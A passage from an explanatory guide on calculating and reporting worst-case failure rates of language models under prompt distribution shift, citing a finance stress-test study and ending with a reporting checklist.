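In a finance study, Ichiba and Shi calibrated the budgets to cover a known stress scenario, then compared the bound with the probability of a rare market loss in that scenario. When volatility doubled, the probability of one such loss rose from 0.017% to 5.7%, and the bound was 29.7%. For a rarer loss after a fall in average returns, the probability was 0.0046% and the bound was 3.2%, nearly 700 times as high.

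Part of this gap exists because their calculation allows combinations of features that no price path can have, just as a ball of vectors includes vectors that no text produces. The rest exists because the bound covers the most damaging shift of a given size, and the scenario was only one such shift. A calibrated rate of 17% is therefore an upper bound for shifts of that size, not a forecast that 17% of prompts will fail after the next one.

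The tester can also run the model on the new prompts from the observed shift. The model's failure rate on them should be no higher than the calculated worst case, allowing for sampling error. If it is higher and the distances to failure came from a search, the search probably missed failures closer to the tested prompts. A rate below the worst case is expected and doesn't confirm that the distances are right. This check needs only one set of model runs and uses prompts that people really sent.

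### What to report

A worst-case failure rate needs the following details before anyone can interpret or reproduce it:

- The transport cost as a formula, with its unit and any weights or scaling. "Edit distance" is too vague, because it could count characters, words or one model's tokens.
- For an embedding distance, the encoder's name and exact version, the pooling method, the input limit and whether the vectors have length 1.
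- The texts a prompt may become, including whether changes of meaning count and which parts of the prompt are fixed.
- The radius, whether it limits the average or every prompt, and the shift it came from. For a measured shift, this includes the dates, the sample sizes, the matching method and the same-distribution baseline.
- The search effort, such as the number of variants tried per prompt and the number of runs per variant, along with any certificates.
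- The worst-case rate as a curve over δ, starting from the nominal rate and with the observed shift marked. Readers who expect a larger or smaller shift can then find the rate for it. Where the tester has both lower and upper limits, the plot should show two curves.
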